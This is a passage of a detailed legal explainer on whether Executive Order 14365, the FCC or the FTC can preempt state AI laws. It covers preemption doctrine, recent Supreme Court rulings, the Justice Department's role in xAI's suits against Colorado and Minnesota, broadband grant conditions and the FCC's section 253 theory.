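# Can the President, the FCC or the FTC Override State AI Laws?

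## When federal action can displace a state law

Preemption is the displacement of a state law by valid federal law. Congress and state legislatures often regulate the same conduct, and when their laws conflict, courts use the doctrine of preemption to decide which law applies.

The question became pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because the states acted first. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted nearly 145, according to a tracker cited in Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* Existing state laws range from limits on election deepfakes to bans on AI-generated bias in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025). Congress rejected a moratorium on such laws in the summer of 2025. That December, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order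 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The power to displace a state law would have to come from the order itself, from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications by wire and radio, or from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The law on whether any of them has that power comes mostly from disputes over mortgages, drug labels and weedkiller.

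### The Supremacy Clause and the forms of preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI, the Constitution, the "Laws of the United States" made in pursuance of it, and treaties override state law, but the clause does not list an administration's policy.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a case unrelated to technology, that a federal interest alone generally does not displace state law. A suicide bomber had injured a soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and the soldier used South Carolina tort law to sue the military contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. An appeals court threw the suit out because of the federal interest in keeping state law away from combat, but the justices disagreed by six votes to three. "There is no federal pre-emption in vacuo," Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, quoting an older case. He explained that the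 federal right or restriction must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. He recognized a narrow exception for "uniquely federal interests", such as the government's procurement contracts, but even there he required a significant conflict with state law. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the Constitution's grant of war powers barred the suit, but he accepted the "in vacuo" sentence as correct.

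Legal Planet's *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026) concludes that the Trump administration will generally have to point to a specific federal statute to displace state climate laws. That reasoning is not limited to climate law.

A valid federal law can displace a state law in three ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes them with examples.

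Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and in 1992 the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on airfare advertising.

Courts infer field preemption, even without an express preemption clause, when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room even to supplement federal law. The registration of foreign nationals is one such field.

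Conflict preemption has two forms. The first is impossibility, where a person cannot obey both laws. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the generic maker could not add the warning that state tort law required. The maker could have asked federal regulators for help, but the Court held that this was not enough to make compliance possible. The second is obstacle preemption, where the state law blocks what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately written a safety standard that let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints during a phase-in period. The Court held that a tort suit treating the lack of an airbag as a defect was preempted because it would have frustrated that plan, even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover the suit.

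As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a preemptive federal law must also regulate private actors, by giving them rights or placing restrictions on them, because Congress has no power to regulate the states directly. A federal law that only told state legislatures not to regulate AI would not meet this condition, but one that gave AI developers a right to do something free of state interference could.

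### When an agency's rule counts as federal law

Congress can authorize an agency to make rules that bind the public, and courts treat those rules as "Laws" under the Supremacy Clause, so they can preempt state law. The leading case is *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan Association v. de la Cuesta* (1982). California courts had limited due-on-sale clauses, which let a lender demand the whole balance of a mortgage when the owner sells the house. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then regulated federal savings and loan associations, had issued a regulation allowing those associations to use such clauses.

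The Supreme Court sided with the Board, holding that federal regulations have "no less pre-emptive effect than federal statutes". If Congress has empowered an agency to regulate and the agency intends a rule to preempt state law, the rule does so unless the agency exceeded its statutory authority or acted arbitrarily.

Whether federal action can displace a state AI law depends almost entirely on that "unless". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in her concurrence in *de la Cuesta*, stressed that the Board's power to preempt was "not limitless", because the statute behind the regulation did not let the Board displace every state and local law that applied to its lenders. Four years later, in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, the Court applied the same principle to the FCC.

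Agencies often publish nonbinding policy statements that explain how they read the law or plan to enforce it. They can do so without the public notice and comment that federal law requires for most binding rules. A company can disregard a policy statement without breaking any law, so it is hard to see how obeying both the statement and a state statute could be impossible.

### The presumption against preemption

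When a federal law's effect on the states is unclear, courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. The Supreme Court gave this presumption against preemption its standard form in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), a dispute over grain warehouses in Illinois. It said that a federal law displaces the states' historic police powers (their general power to govern for health, safety and welfare) only if that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The Court found such a purpose in the federal warehouse statute and set aside Illinois's rules on the matters the statute covered.

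The presumption against preemption helped the plaintiff more in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the manufacturer's warning inadequate even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The manufacturer argued both impossibility and obstacle preemption. The Supreme Court rejected the impossibility argument because FDA rules let the manufacturer strengthen a warning on its own initiative. It rejected the obstacle argument because it found no sign that Congress meant FDA approval to prevent states from requiring stronger warnings.

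The Court applied the presumption in *Wyeth* even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century. It explained that the presumption depends on the historic presence of state law. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *United States v. Locke* (2000), where the Court refused to apply the presumption to state rules on maritime commerce, an area with a long history of federal regulation. The Congressional Research Service considers the question unsettled. It could matter if a federal agency argued that state AI laws intrude on communications, which the federal government has also long regulated.

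*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) more clearly limited the presumption against preemption. The case concerned whether federal bankruptcy law barred Puerto Rico's own scheme for restructuring its public utilities' debts. Because the bankruptcy statute had an express preemption clause, the Court said it would read the clause's plain wording without any presumption. By the Congressional Research Service's 2023 count, the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had since dropped the presumption in express preemption cases, while the Third Circuit kept it for areas that states have historically regulated. But *Franklin* did not concern implied preemption, which a federal agency would mostly have to argue without an express clause for AI.

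Some lawyers would drop the presumption against preemption everywhere. Dinh (2007), a law professor testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that the Constitution's text, structure and history don't support it, that the Supremacy Clause if anything favors preemption, and that the same is true when the federal rule comes from an agency instead of Congress. The Court did not follow him in *Wyeth* two years later, but it has never applied the presumption consistently. The Congressional Research Service lists seven preemption rulings between 2000 and 2013 in which the Court found for federal law without relying on the presumption. The presumption therefore helps the states, but I wouldn't rest a case on it.

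The presumption against preemption is strongest in fields the states have long regulated, and Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, would limit it to those fields. Many state AI laws fall within them. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Bloomberg Government that the subjects states have addressed so far, including elections, privacy and consumer protection, are longstanding areas of state competence.

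The most recent major ruling, the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), changed little of this. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" those required under it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a cancer warning, and its regulations required Monsanto to use the approved label. The justices held, seven to two, that the statute expressly preempted Durnell's claim. The majority never mentioned the presumption, which is consistent with *Franklin* but does not settle the circuit split. It also declined to decide Monsanto's implied preemption argument. The law firm Wiley, in *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in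 Pesticide Labeling* (2026), likewise reads the decision as applying one statute's express clause.

After *Hencely*, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026) suggested that Monsanto might struggle to get five votes. Monsanto got seven in June, including those of Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Barrett, who had rejected preemption in April. A statute supported preemption in the June case but not in the April one.

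Thomas also wrote separately in *Durnell* to question whether agency action can preempt state law at all. He reads "Laws" to mean what Congress passes and presents to the President, and an agency's rule is neither that kind of law nor a treaty. He conceded that where courts do give agency action the force of law, states should probably not require a company to contradict it. No other justice joined him, so *de la Cuesta* remains the rule.

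### Who decides how far an agency's power reaches

For forty years, an agency that wanted to preempt state law had a large advantage in court. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently.

*City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) concerned a federal statute that required local governments to act on applications for wireless antennas within a "reasonable period of time". The FCC had ruled that this presumptively meant 90 days for some applications and 150 for others. Two Texas cities objected that Congress had never given the FCC power to interpret that provision. The Court held that judges owed the agency deference on that question too. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that a court should decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency authority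 before considering deference.

The Supreme Court largely adopted Roberts's view in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Writing for the Court, he held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide independently whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and that they may not defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous. The decision ended *Chevron* deference, including the deference *City of Arlington* had allowed on the scope of an agency's own authority. An agency claiming power over state AI laws now has to convince a judge that its reading of the statute is the best one.

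After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term or decide what is "appropriate". A judge then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them. Judges may also give respect to an agency's interpretation when its reasoning is thorough, consistent and persuasive. *Loper Bright* did not reopen earlier cases that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*.

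In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court rejected Durnell's argument, based on *Loper Bright*, that the EPA's labeling procedures went beyond the pesticide statute. The Court did so without deferring to the agency, because the statute expressly authorizes the EPA to issue regulations and directs it to determine whether a pesticide's labeling complies.

Even before 2024, courts gave agencies less deference on preemption. In a 2006 preamble to a labeling rule, the FDA said that state suits like Levine's conflicted with federal law. The Court gave that statement no weight in *Wyeth* because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment. The Court does not defer to an agency's conclusion that federal law preempts state law, but it will consider the agency's explanation of how a state law affects a federal program. It did so in *Geier*, where the Transportation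 Department had consistently explained why it wanted a mix of restraints.

The major questions doctrine is another obstacle to preemption by a federal agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required "clear congressional authorization" before the EPA could use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to push power generation away from coal, because the claimed power was of vast economic and political significance. A year earlier, when it blocked a federal moratorium on evictions, the Court required very clear language from Congress for agency action that significantly alters the balance between federal and state power. It seems a weak defense of AI preemption to say that it would remove burdens, whereas those agencies were imposing them. Authority to void state laws on a technology used across the whole economy is a large power in either case, and using it would take power from the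 states.

### Four questions for each route

These rules reduce to four questions for the executive order, the FCC and the FTC.

1. Is the federal act binding law? A statute is, and so is a valid regulation. A policy statement is not.
2. Did Congress delegate power over this subject? A judge now answers this independently, and a broad claim over AI would need clear words in the statute.
3. Does the act really conflict with the state law? Kohler observes that courts want a genuine conflict and not a hypothetical one. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubts that existing federal regulations conflict with many of the state laws the administration dislikes. Companies facing heavy compliance costs could have sued on that ground themselves, he points out, and he knew of none that had done so against the most prominent state AI laws.
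4. How much weight does the agency's own view carry? That depends on whether Congress gave the agency discretion on the point and, if not, on how persuasive its reasoning is.

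## What the executive order can do by itself

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, is a set of instructions to federal officials. Signing it did not void any state law. As Bullock points out, the order does not even purport to preempt state laws, although some headlines at the time suggested otherwise.

### The order's nine sections

Trump opens the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by complaining that companies face a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The only law he singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to produce false results. A draft that leaked in November also included an attack on California's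 SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to create safety protocols, but Bullock notes that the final version left the attack out.

Section 2 of the order is a single sentence that makes it US policy to sustain the country's dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Sections 3 to 8 assign the work of carrying out that policy.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
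| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Assess whether other discretionary grants can carry similar conditions | None |
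| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws | None |

Section 9 requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and does not change the agencies' statutory authority. If Congress never gave the FCC power over AI, for example, section 6 cannot do so.

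These sections do not require, allow or prohibit any conduct by AI companies. A company that followed Colorado's rules the day after Trump signed the order did not violate it. Trump also acknowledged that the national standard he wanted did not exist yet. He wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create one, and that officials should act against the most onerous state laws in the meantime.

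### When a president's act can displace state law

A more aggressive order could have declared certain state laws void. Whether that would have worked depends on three Supreme Court cases about where a president's power comes from.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. In a concurrence that later courts have relied on more than Black's opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has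 authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president goes against Congress's expressed or implied will.

An executive order can override state law if it rests on sufficient authority. *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974) began when a letter carriers' union in Virginia published a list of "scabs" who had not joined, along with a definition that called a scab a traitor. Three of the listed carriers sued for libel under Virginia law, and a jury awarded them $55,000 each. The Supreme Court threw out the awards. President Richard Nixon had issued an executive order giving federal employees the right to organize, and the Court read it as protecting this kind of speech in a labor dispute. It held that the order was valid and could displace Virginia's libel law. Nixon had authority because the order concerned the government's own workforce, and a statute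 let the president regulate the conduct of executive branch employees.

Neither condition held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had never been told of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. Texas refused because Medellín had raised the claim too late under state procedural rules. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. It found Bush's foreign policy interests compelling but held that neither the treaties nor any statute authorized him to make the international ruling binding on the states.

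The *Garamendi* line of foreign affairs cases does not support preemption by Trump's order, although a defender could point to the order's description of AI as a race with adversaries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court held that a president's agreements with foreign governments over Holocaust-era insurance claims displaced a California disclosure law. But in *Medellín* the Court confined that line of cases to the settlement of claims with other countries, a practice Congress had accepted for generations, and Trump's order carries out no such settlement.

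On Jackson's scale, an order voiding state AI laws would start in a weak position. No statute authorizes it, and Congress rejected a moratorium on those laws only months before Trump signed EO 14365. Government lawyers could fairly reply that Congress did not forbid such an order by failing to pass a bill, and so was silent rather than opposed. They would still need to find the authority elsewhere. *Austin* suggests that Trump could set rules for how federal employees use AI and that those rules would override conflicting state laws, but it does not suggest the same for rules governing private developers.

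### What the Justice Department can argue in court

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, with members from the Justice Department's leadership, its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. The department's memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the order's three grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

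All three depend on existing law. A judge would not strike down a state statute as inconsistent with section 2 of the order, because section 2 only states a policy. Preemption by federal regulation is the obvious argument, but few existing regulations seem to conflict with state AI laws. Bullock expected the task force to find "slim pickings" until the government issued new regulations.

The department's first intervention against a state AI law fits that prediction. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law that Trump had singled out, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The law, SB 24-205, was due to take effect on June 30. It required companies that built or used certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination against consumers. They also had to disclose information about algorithms used for sensitive purposes such as mortgage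 lending and hiring, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with its own complaint, which relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection rather than on preemption. That guarantee limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. One target of the complaint was an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the exemption let companies intentionally treat people differently without the justification the Constitution requires. The complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, and the department's press statement did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.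 The firm still thinks the intervention could well be a product of Trump's order.

The equal protection argument was probably better than the preemption argument, but much narrower. Colorado could have deleted the exemption to answer the objection to it. Winning on equal protection would also have done little against a law like SB 53, which is about safety protocols and does not sort people by race or sex.

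Colorado rewrote the law in May, before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent on federal power over state AI laws. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but the law already faced opposition within the state. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, had criticized it publicly and, by Bullock's account, had supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

The department took a smaller part in xAI's next case. In May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification" by a combined legislative vote of 197 to 1. The law bars the owners of websites, apps and software from letting users make realistic nude images of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists the First Amendment as the company's only legal theory.

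On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It took no side on whether the judge should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A state law does not conflict with federal law just because it goes further, as the drug-label ruling in *Wyeth* showed.

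Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, which suggested that it did not face irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, so the ruling gives little indication of how strong the company's case is. xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit, and Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

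The Minnesota filing also showed the limits of the order's exception for child safety. Supporters of the ban had said that AI-generated child sexual abuse material was one of the harms it addressed. Bullock had warned in December 2025 that the exception covers only the legislative recommendation in section 8, so the Justice Department could still oppose child safety laws in court.

The other ground the order names is the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate commerce. It applies even where Congress has passed no law, so it is not a form of preemption. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that some state AI laws burden the national market far more than they help residents. It relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens "clearly excessive" in relation to a law's local benefits. The main obstacle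 is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in tight confinement, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The producers had conceded that California was not favoring its own farmers, and the Court refused to strike down a law just because it had large effects elsewhere. Most of the justices left some form of the *Pike* test standing, so the argument could still succeed. But a judge would have to decide that a state legislature was wrong about the safety benefits of its own law, and Bullock thinks that unlikely for the best-known state AI laws. A law that exempted the state's own developers would be much easier to challenge.

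### Broadband money and the missing list

The threat to withhold grants could change state policy without preempting anything, since a state that gave up the money could keep enforcing its law. The main target is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it, and about $21 billion is left over after the planned cost of building networks. States would argue that Congress divided the money by formula and never let NTIA withhold it over unrelated AI laws. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told NTIA in March that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility over how to use the funds. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down immigration conditions on transportation grants, partly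 because the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority. But the BEAD statute gives the government unusual protection. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court hearing a challenge under the statute can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around that limit by arguing that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether, though Bullock calls this exception narrow. He gives the states a decent chance but says no one knows for sure.

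The restrictions depend on Commerce first identifying the onerous laws, and there is no public sign that it had done so by early December 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on April 24 that the evaluation, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement had all missed their March 11 deadline. The delay also held up section 6, because the FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce identifies the laws. The White House published the legislative recommendation on March 20 as *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

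NTIA's September notice about part of the remaining broadband money dealt with homes and businesses that still lacked service. NTIA would issue guidance on other uses only after it knew what that round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The steps in the notice could take about nine months. At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance, Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

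The threat has had some effect even without formal conditions. Louisiana legislators halted AI bills after the White House brought up the state's broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. That fits Bullock's expectation that the threat would work best in states that need the money and have political reasons to avoid a fight with Trump. California faced a similar choice over its telecommunications rules in November, when advocacy groups urged it to turn down $1.4 billion because they feared the grant conditions would override state regulations. Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that a letter from the state's utility regulator had not changed NTIA's position.

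Federal pressure has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that 29 states enacted such laws in the first half of 2026. It suggests that the pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws without dramatically reducing the number of laws.

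## The FCC and the Communications Act

Unlike the president, the FCC has a statutory duty to preempt certain state laws. Section 253 of the Communications Act directs it to block state and local requirements that prohibit anyone from providing telecommunications service, such as ordinary telephone service. The FCC has used that power against exclusive local franchises and duplicate fees for running cable along public roads. But most state AI laws have little to do with telephone service, and courts have often refused to let the FCC preempt beyond the powers Congress gave it.

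### The telephone depreciation case

The Communications Act of 1934 divided telephone regulation between the federal government and the states. Section 151 gave the new FCC authority over interstate and foreign communication. Section 152(b) denied it jurisdiction over the "charges, classifications, practices, services, facilities, or regulations" connected with intrastate service. The equipment was harder to divide, because the same wires and switches carried both local and long-distance calls.

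In 1980 and 1981 the FCC changed how telephone companies accounted for depreciation, the gradual loss of their equipment's value. One change let them correct a depreciation schedule midway if the original estimate was wrong. Another had them record the cost of wiring a home or office as an expense in the year they installed the wiring, instead of spreading it over many years. Customers' bills covered depreciation, so the method affected rates. The companies wanted states to use the new methods in setting local rates too. Depreciation made up 10 to 15 percent of the revenue the companies needed from those rates.

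The FCC first said that states could keep their own depreciation methods, then reversed itself in 1983. It argued that section 220 of the Act, which required it to set depreciation rules for carriers, automatically displaced different state rules. It also argued that slow depreciation by the states would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. A federal appeals court accepted the second argument.

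In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to two against the FCC. Justice William Brennan wrote that section 152(b) barred the FCC from regulating depreciation for local rates, and that section 220 was not clear enough to override that bar. He added that the FCC could not preempt state law just because doing so might serve federal policy, since an agency "literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" a state's law, until Congress gives it that power.

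Brennan left room for an exception when regulators cannot separate the interstate and intrastate parts of a service. His example was an FCC decision to let customers connect their own telephones. State regulators had tried to forbid this unless the customer used the phone only for interstate calls. Hardly anyone owns a phone just for interstate calls, so the state rule would have canceled the federal one, and the FCC could preempt the state rule. The exception did not cover depreciation because accountants could split a switch's cost between interstate and intrastate service and depreciate each part by a different method.

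Lawyers call this the impossibility exception. It concerns whether a service can be divided between state and federal regulators, unlike impossibility preemption, which concerns a person who cannot obey both state and federal law. A defender of FCC action on AI could argue that a chatbot service is as hard to separate into in-state and interstate parts as telephone service. That may be true, but the FCC would still need to show that the state law interferes with a valid federal rule.

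### Preemption by not regulating

In 1996 Congress added two categories of service to the Communications Act. A telecommunications service carries information between points the user chooses, without changing it. The FCC has broad power over these services under Title II. An information service lets people generate, store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications. It falls under Title I, which gives the FCC very little power.

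The FCC came to use the information service category to block state regulation. In 2004 it classified an early internet calling service as an information service and announced that utility-style state regulation would conflict with its policy of leaving such services unregulated. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, accepted this theory in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018). It held that Minnesota could not regulate Charter's internet-based phone service because "any state regulation of an information service" conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation.

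Taken literally, that sentence would protect chatbots from state law too, so *Lange* is probably the FCC's most helpful precedent. But it is shaky. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause.

The same year, the D.C. Circuit rejected the theory in *Mozilla v. FCC*, a case about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. The FCC had put broadband under Title II in 2015 to impose net neutrality rules. In 2018 it moved broadband back to Title I, repealed most of the rules, and barred states from adopting the requirements it had dropped.

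The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to move broadband to Title I but struck down its ban on state rules. As Spiwak recounts, the majority held that the FCC had given up the authority it needed to preempt the states when it took broadband out of Title II. The impossibility exception could not supply that authority, because it "presupposes the existence of statutory authority to regulate". The judges wrote that Congress could have let the FCC cancel state laws just by "washing its hands" of its own authority, but had not done so.

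The court left room for the FCC to argue that a particular state law conflicted with the surviving parts of the FCC's order, but the agency would have to explain how that law undermined them.

Judge Stephen Williams argued in dissent that the majority would let the FCC protect strict regulation from state interference but not light regulation, and he saw no sign that Congress wanted this. He also argued that state rules would end up governing interstate traffic, since nobody can sort internet traffic by state. His objection is serious, but it would help the FCC less with AI, because he relied partly on the FCC's power to put broadband back under Title II whenever it chose, and the FCC has never had such power over AI models.

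Two more appeals courts followed *Mozilla*. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's net neutrality law. It added that if Congress had meant to displace every state rule touching interstate communications, it would not have needed specific preemption provisions like section 253. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld a New York law that requires internet providers to offer low-income customers a plan at $15 or $20 a month, depending on speed. The court reasoned that because Title I gave the FCC no power over broadband prices, the agency could not preempt the state's price rules.

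The FCC tried to recover its authority in 2024 by returning broadband to Title II. The Sixth Circuit struck down that order in 2025, applying *Loper Bright* to decide for itself that broadband is an information service. The FCC can therefore no longer regain power over state broadband laws just by reclassifying broadband. The decision also bears on AI. The court remarked that "everyone agrees" that websites such as Google and Netflix offer information services, and an AI chatbot looks much more like those websites than like a telephone line.

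### The theory for AI

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr then told a Politico conference that the agency had "some authorities under Section 253" if a state law prohibited the deployment of "modern infrastructure". Harold Feld quotes the remark in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, an article for the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, and objects that section 253 protects telecommunications service and does not mention modern infrastructure.

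On September 30, 2025, the FCC released a notice of inquiry, an early request for comments that does not propose any rule. Nearly all of it concerned the delays and fees that companies face when they lay cable. In one sentence of paragraph 53, the FCC (2025) said that AI was starting to play a bigger role in communications and asked if it should consider whether state laws limiting the use of AI were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications service. The FCC did not name any such law, but it asserted that it could declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with section 253 without waiting for a dispute over a particular one.

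The wording of section 253 gives the FCC some basis for preempting state laws. It covers any state or local "legal requirement" that has "the effect of prohibiting" telecommunications service, even if the state never bans the service outright. The FCC says a requirement has this effect if it materially limits a company's ability to compete. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of two FCC orders that relied on section 253 to limit local permit delays and fees. Section 253 also explicitly covers intrastate service, so the FCC would not face the obstacle it faced in 1986.

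Telephone companies use AI to run their networks. The trade group INCOMPAS (2025) urged the FCC to look "beyond physical construction" and examine restrictions on using AI for spam detection, call routing and customer service. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, pointed to AI that manages networks and repairs faults automatically.

Twenty-three attorneys general, including the Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, answered in *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (2025). They mainly argued that section 253 does not cover AI because AI is an information service. They wrote that AI products use telecommunications but do not provide it. They also complained that neither the FCC nor the companies supporting it had defined AI. They said the FCC's theory would let it stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically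 filed a brief full of invented citations. That example is a stretch, because the FCC would still have to show an effect on telephone service. They made a stronger, broader argument that preempting state law on a technology used across the economy would raise a major question, and that section 253 does not mention AI.

Feld goes further and doubts that AI qualifies as an information service. The Act defines an information service as one offered "via telecommunications", and chatbots reach their users over broadband, which the Sixth Circuit says is not a telecommunications service. The same court's remark about websites supports the opposite view. But the FCC gains nothing if Feld is right, since section 253 would not cover AI whether or not it is an information service.

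Spiwak is the most persuasive critic of using the Communications Act to preempt state AI laws because he wants those laws preempted. He is president of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, and warns that AI companies face "Death by Fifty State Cuts". But he puts the chance of preemption through the Act at "slim to none" and urges Congress to act instead.

He points out that the Supreme Court has refused to broaden section 253 for policy reasons. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), cities argued that the section's protection for "any entity" let them offer telecommunications service despite a state ban. The FCC had reluctantly concluded that it had no power to help them, and the Court agreed. *Nixon* concerned a state's control over its own cities, so it does not directly protect laws that regulate private AI companies.

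### Two laws under section 253

California's SB 53, which covers safety protocols for advanced AI, also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Suppose the FCC tried to preempt this reporting requirement.

The FCC would first have to identify a telecommunications service that the reporting duty prohibits. An AI developer that offers a chatbot does not provide one. The FCC could instead point to a telephone company that uses the developer's model to route calls. But the developer would file the report, and the telephone company could keep using the model. At most, the developer might pass some of the cost on to the telephone company.

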